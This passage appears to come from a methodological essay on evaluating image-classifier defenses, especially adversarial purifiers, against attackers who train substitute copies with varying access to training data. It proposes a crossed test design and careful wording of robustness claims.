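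But the same realism also makes attackers stronger. Someone posting such a picture doesn't care whether viewers can see that he altered it, as long as it still shows the person, so he has no reason to stay within a perturbation budget of 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues tested an attack that draws a random line across a handwritten digit. Against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network, then the best defense of its kind, the attack needed a median of 6 queries to cause an error, and it used no weights or training data. If a tester withholds data to make the attacker realistic but keeps the small perturbation budget, the test is realistic only where that helps the defense.

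Gilmer and colleagues also quote Huang and colleagues, who warn that a model of the attacker can be too pessimistic if it gives the attacker everything. Huang and colleagues also ask researchers to work out what a realistic attacker can know and "to quantify the effects of that information". That is a reason to run the test both with and without the data, to show how much the data helps the attacker.

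How much realism matters also depends on the test's purpose. Carlini and colleagues contrast a spam filter whose attackers can't see the model with a self-driving car's vision system, where the tester may want to know the worst that could happen. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a deliberate search might find it quickly. In that kind of test, the attack is used to find rare failures, so it doesn't matter whether any real person has the data it uses.

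### Is the white-box test the wrong benchmark?

Collaert and colleagues, who designed the FlowPure purifiers, accept that white-box tests show the theoretical limits of a defense. But they question using these tests as the main benchmark, since every purifier did badly in them. They recommend more work on defense-blind attacks, which they consider closer to practice now that many classifiers have public weights. They also see some value in query-based tests, though these often allow more queries than a real attacker could make.

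They are right that few attackers will have the weights of a private purifier, but the defense-blind attack they prefer is a poor basis for choosing a purifier. On CIFAR-10, their deterministic purifier trained on PGD images scored best of the seven against defense-blind PGD and second worst against the white-box attack. The white-box scores also varied enough to distinguish the purifiers.

An attacker who doesn't know the defense can also learn about it easily. FlowPure's code is public, so an attacker who suspects that a system uses it can download it. He then lacks only the trained weights. Neither of Collaert and colleagues' two settings covers an attacker who trains his own weights as a substitute.

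### A gap in 164 attacks

Researchers have rarely studied attackers with plenty of imperfect data. Suya and colleagues classified 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, published between 2014 and 2023, by what each assumes about four properties: whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, how closely the attacker's data matches the target's, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a decent model.

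The quality of an attacker's data doesn't always match its quantity. Someone attacking a face recognition system might have a handful of photographs taken under exactly the right conditions, but too few to train on. For an attack on a medical classifier, they might have all of ImageNet, which is large but consists mostly of everyday objects rather than medical images.

The table shows how many of four kinds of access the surveyed attacks cover: no queries, queries that return only a label, queries that return the scores of the top few labels, and queries that return every score.

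| Match with the target's data | Too little data to train a good model | Enough data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Complete | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Suya and colleagues found no attacks for an attacker who has plenty of data, but whose data matches the target model's training data only partly or not at all. They think this may be the most relevant case in practice, because attackers can collect large amounts of roughly similar data from the internet but can rarely sample from a private training distribution.

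Some of the survey's cells are empty because of how it sorts attacks. If an attack uses only a pretrained surrogate, Suya and colleagues count the attacker as having no data, even though training that surrogate took a lot of data. They put Richards and colleagues' work in the column for too little data, although those attackers trained every surrogate from scratch on half of a standard dataset. Jalwana and colleagues' work, which used two million downloaded pictures, would fit one of the empty cells, but it came after the survey.

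A bigger limitation is that Suya and colleagues' complete-match category covers both an attacker with the target's exact training images and one with different images from the same source, because they measure overlap between distributions, not datasets. Fenaux and Kerschbaum separate these two cases. A test of shared training data has to separate them too, for the defense component as well as the classifier.

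### A crossed test

Such a test needs to vary independently whether the component shares pictures with the target and whether the attacker shares pictures with the component. If the component is a purifier and the dataset is CIFAR-10, for example, the tester randomly splits the 50,000 training pictures into three blocks of 16,000, called A, B and C, and keeps the remaining 2,000 for tuning.

The classifier and one purifier train on block A, and a second purifier of the same design trains on block B. The attacker has the classifier's weights and the purifier's design, and he trains a set of copies of the purifier on each block. The table shows which copies he uses.

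| Purifier under attack | Copies share all the purifier's pictures | Copies share none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the classifier's pictures (A) | Copies from A | Copies from C |
| Trained on other pictures (B) | Copies from B | Copies from C |

Every network trains on 16,000 pictures, so an attacker who lacks the purifier's pictures still has as much training data as one who has them. This follows Richards and colleagues, who used equal-sized training sets for classifiers.

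The tester also runs a defense-blind attack and a white-box attack on each purifier. This gives each purifier four robust accuracies, plus an accuracy on clean pictures. All the attacks should use the same perturbation budget and the same new test pictures.

The purifiers and copies must start from random weights, because shared pretrained weights could hide the difference between the blocks. A tester interested in downloaded models should test them as a separate condition.

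Results on the attacker's own surrogate can be a poor guide to when to stop an attack. Suya and colleagues found that altered pictures often fool the surrogate almost immediately, while their success on the real target keeps rising. One attack's success rate on the target rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran longer. But against an adversarially trained target, another attack peaked after about ten steps and then got worse, even though its loss on the surrogate kept improving. The attacker can handle both cases by training one extra surrogate on each block, leaving it out of the attack, and stopping when success on it levels off. A real attacker could do this too, since the method requires no access to the defense.

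Each of the three blocks needs eight copies to attack and one to rehearse on, so one round of the test takes 27 copies, two purifiers and a classifier, or 30 networks in all. One round isn't enough, because networks trained from different random starts vary, and five rounds take 150 networks. At the 1.25 hours that Richards and colleagues needed for each CIFAR-100 classifier, training would take about 188 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 312.5 hours for their own CIFAR-100 experiment. Diffusion purifiers would take much longer to train. The blocks should swap roles between rounds in case one contains easier pictures.

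The full design probably takes too much compute to run on large photographs. Richards and colleagues estimated that repeating their study on ImageNet would take about 40,000 processor hours. A builder with less compute could drop the second purifier and keep the two sets of copies. That would still measure how much the purifier's training pictures help an attacker, but not whether sharing them with the classifier makes a difference.

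### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They are robust accuracies for the purifier that trained on the classifier's pictures.

| Attacker | What he has | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-blind | The classifier's weights | 80% |
| Copies trained on other pictures | Also the purifier's design and similar pictures | 50% |
| Copies trained on the same pictures | Also the purifier's exact training pictures | 35% |
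| White-box | All the weights | 10% |

Adapting the attack to the purifier lowers the defense's score by 30 points, from 80 to 50. Sharing the training pictures lowers it another 15 points, to 35, and leaking the weights lowers it another 25, to 10.

A tester without the second row would see accuracy fall from 80% to 35% and might blame all 45 points on shared data, three times the real figure. Avoiding this mistake is the main reason to train copies on separate pictures. An attacker who has never seen any of the purifier's training pictures can cause most of the drop in this example, so keeping those pictures secret wouldn't prevent it.

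The 30-point drop still reflects several advantages combined: this attacker knows that there is a purifier, knows its design and has enough similar pictures to copy it. Repeating the test with copies of a purifier of a different design would show how much of the drop depends on knowing the exact design. Wang and colleagues' results on diffusion purifiers suggest that a rough copy can be enough.

Suppose the second purifier, trained on pictures the classifier never saw, scores 77%, 49%, 41% and 10% against the same four attackers. The attacker gains 49 − 41 = 8 points from having this purifier's pictures, compared with 15 for the first purifier. The 7-point difference depends on the purifier and the classifier sharing data. If it were zero, the attacker would gain as much from the purifier's pictures whether or not the classifier had also trained on them.

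How far such differences can be trusted depends on how much they vary between rounds. If the 15 points were the average of 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 over five rounds, the standard error would be about 2.1 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9 to 21, which is clear evidence of an effect. The 7-point difference compares two such averages. If the second purifier varied as much, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 points, and five rounds would barely be enough to distinguish it from zero.

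Testing more pictures would reduce only the error that comes from the choice of pictures. For a given set of networks, an accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 pictures has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Testing 10,000 pictures would cut this to 0.5 points, but the tester still would not know how another purifier trained in the same way would behave.

### When a stronger attacker does worse

Suppose the white-box attack in the example had left 45% accuracy instead of 10%. The defense would then appear safer against an attacker who has its weights than against one who has only copies trained on the same data, whose attack left 35%. This can't be right if the attacker with the weights also has the training data, because he could ignore the weights, train the same copies and submit the same adversarial pictures. His best attack must therefore leave 35% accuracy or less.

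Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. Apart from sampling error, the usual cause is a faulty stronger attack, which may have got stuck or been misled by a defense that masks its gradients. The copies may have smoother gradients than the real component. Both results are upper bounds on white-box robust accuracy, so until the tester finds a better white-box attack, 35% is the tighter bound and 45% shouldn't be reported as the main result.

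*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing which levels the value exceeds. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a white-box attack with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Adversarial images made on an adversarially trained network without the encoding cut the accuracy to 67%. A white-box attack that replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients cut it to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool.

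Suya and colleagues adapted a query-based attack to use the confidence score of the top label, and it mostly did worse than an existing attack that uses only the label. The extra score can't have made the target harder to attack, so the adapted attack must have used it badly.

The rule applies only when one attacker has everything the other has. In the crossed test, one attacker has the purifier's pictures, the other has block C, and neither has both. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's framework, these are different pieces of information, and neither includes the other. If copies trained on other pictures work better, that may be surprising, but it doesn't prove that an attack is broken. Richards and colleagues found this kind of pattern between classifiers on CIFAR-10.

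A large enough budget also limits the accuracy of any classifier. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change each by up to 0.5, he can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes can't be higher than 10%. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a defense whose designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget. The paper's attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 5% at a budget of only 0.031.

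Scores can fall in the expected order even if some of the attacks were weak. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of thirteen published defenses, almost all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. One was k-WTA, the discontinuous activation function in Mahmood and colleagues' query tests. With adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16% when the attacker estimated smoothed gradients from 20,000 small changes to each picture. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own. A tester running the crossed test should therefore put similar effort into each attacker. Otherwise, the 15 points attributed to shared data might only reflect better tuning of one set of attacks.

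*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends combining several attacks picture by picture. Suppose two attacks each fool the system on 40 of 100 pictures, and 25 pictures are in both groups. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but together they fool the system on 55 pictures and leave 45%. A white-box attacker can combine attacks this way because he can check each picture before sending it, at least if the defense isn't random. An attacker who has only copies and can't query the system doesn't know which of his two altered versions of a picture will work, so the tester should use the rehearsal copy to choose one attack for him in advance.

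### Equal data and extra data

Even when each network trains on 16,000 pictures, the two defended systems differ in how many distinct pictures they learn from. The total is 16,000 if the purifier shares the classifier's pictures and 32,000 if it trains on another block. If the system with separate training data is more robust, the reason could be the separation or the extra variety.

No single comparison removes this problem, but it helps to also train both networks on A and B together. The system still trains on 32,000 different pictures, but the two networks now share all of them. If this system does at least as well as the separated one, there is little reason to credit the separation. If it does worse, even though each network has twice as many pictures, the case for separation is much stronger. The attacker's copies of this purifier should also train on 32,000 pictures. CIFAR-10 has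 too few pictures left for a fully separate set of that size, so this control needs smaller blocks or a larger dataset.

Comparisons between published defenses have the same difficulty. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, labels entries that used extra training data so that readers don't mistake the benefit of more images for the benefit of a better method. A similar label would be useful for defended systems, but a yes or no wouldn't be enough, because a classifier might use only the standard training set while its purifier comes from a diffusion model trained on millions of other images. The label would need to give the source and number of training images for each trained part, including any pretrained weights, and show which of those images are publicly available.

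Extra data can have two different effects. It may make a system harder to fool no matter what the attacker has, which a white-box test would reveal. Or it may only make the component harder to copy, which would protect only against attackers who rely on copies, and only until the data leaked. A grey-box score alone can't distinguish between these effects.

### Wording a claim that depends on secret data

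*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives a model of a testable claim, which states the accuracy, the type and size of the perturbation budget, and the attacker's access. A claim that depends on secret data has to say more. With the invented numbers from the worked example, it could read:

> The system is 50% accurate on new CIFAR-10 pictures under our strongest attack by someone who has the classifier's weights, the purifier's design and 16,000 other pictures from the same source. The attack changes no pixel value by more than 8/255. The attacker doesn't have the purifier's weights or training pictures and can't query the system. Accuracy falls to 35% if the purifier's training pictures leak and to 10% if its weights leak.

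One common use of "grey-box" would also justify calling the same system "80% robust in the grey-box setting", but a buyer would learn almost nothing from that description.

A report on CIFAR-10 should lead with the 35% figure, because anyone can download the training pictures. The 50% figure is relevant to a builder whose training pictures are private, such as the hospital, but that builder still has to explain why they are likely to stay private. The pictures could leak through contractors who label them, partners who supply them, or old backups.

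The wording of the claim also determines which attacks can refute it. Carlini and colleagues say that anyone attacking a defense should stay within the threat model its designers stated. An attack that uses the private training pictures would be useful research, but it wouldn't refute a claim that excludes them. Builders therefore have a reason to state the exclusion clearly, and readers can reasonably be wary when it appears only after someone has broken the defense.

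*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports an attack that reduced the accuracy of image quilting, a defense that uses a database of clean patches, to 0%. The paper adds in a footnote, based on correspondence with the defense's designers, that the defense may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. That may be true, but the patches came from ImageNet's public training set, so an attacker could build his own database. To test the suggestion, someone would have to specify what stays secret and measure accuracy against such an attacker.

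A claim should also cover what happens if the purifier's training pictures leak. Retraining the purifier on the same pictures from a new random start would leave the example system's accuracy at about 35%, because the attacker's copies of the purifier would be as close to the new one as to the old one. Retraining it on new pictures from the same source would bring accuracy back to about 50%, since the leaked pictures would then only be similar to its training data. Accuracy wouldn't return to the original 80%, which depended on the attacker not knowing about the purifier at all.
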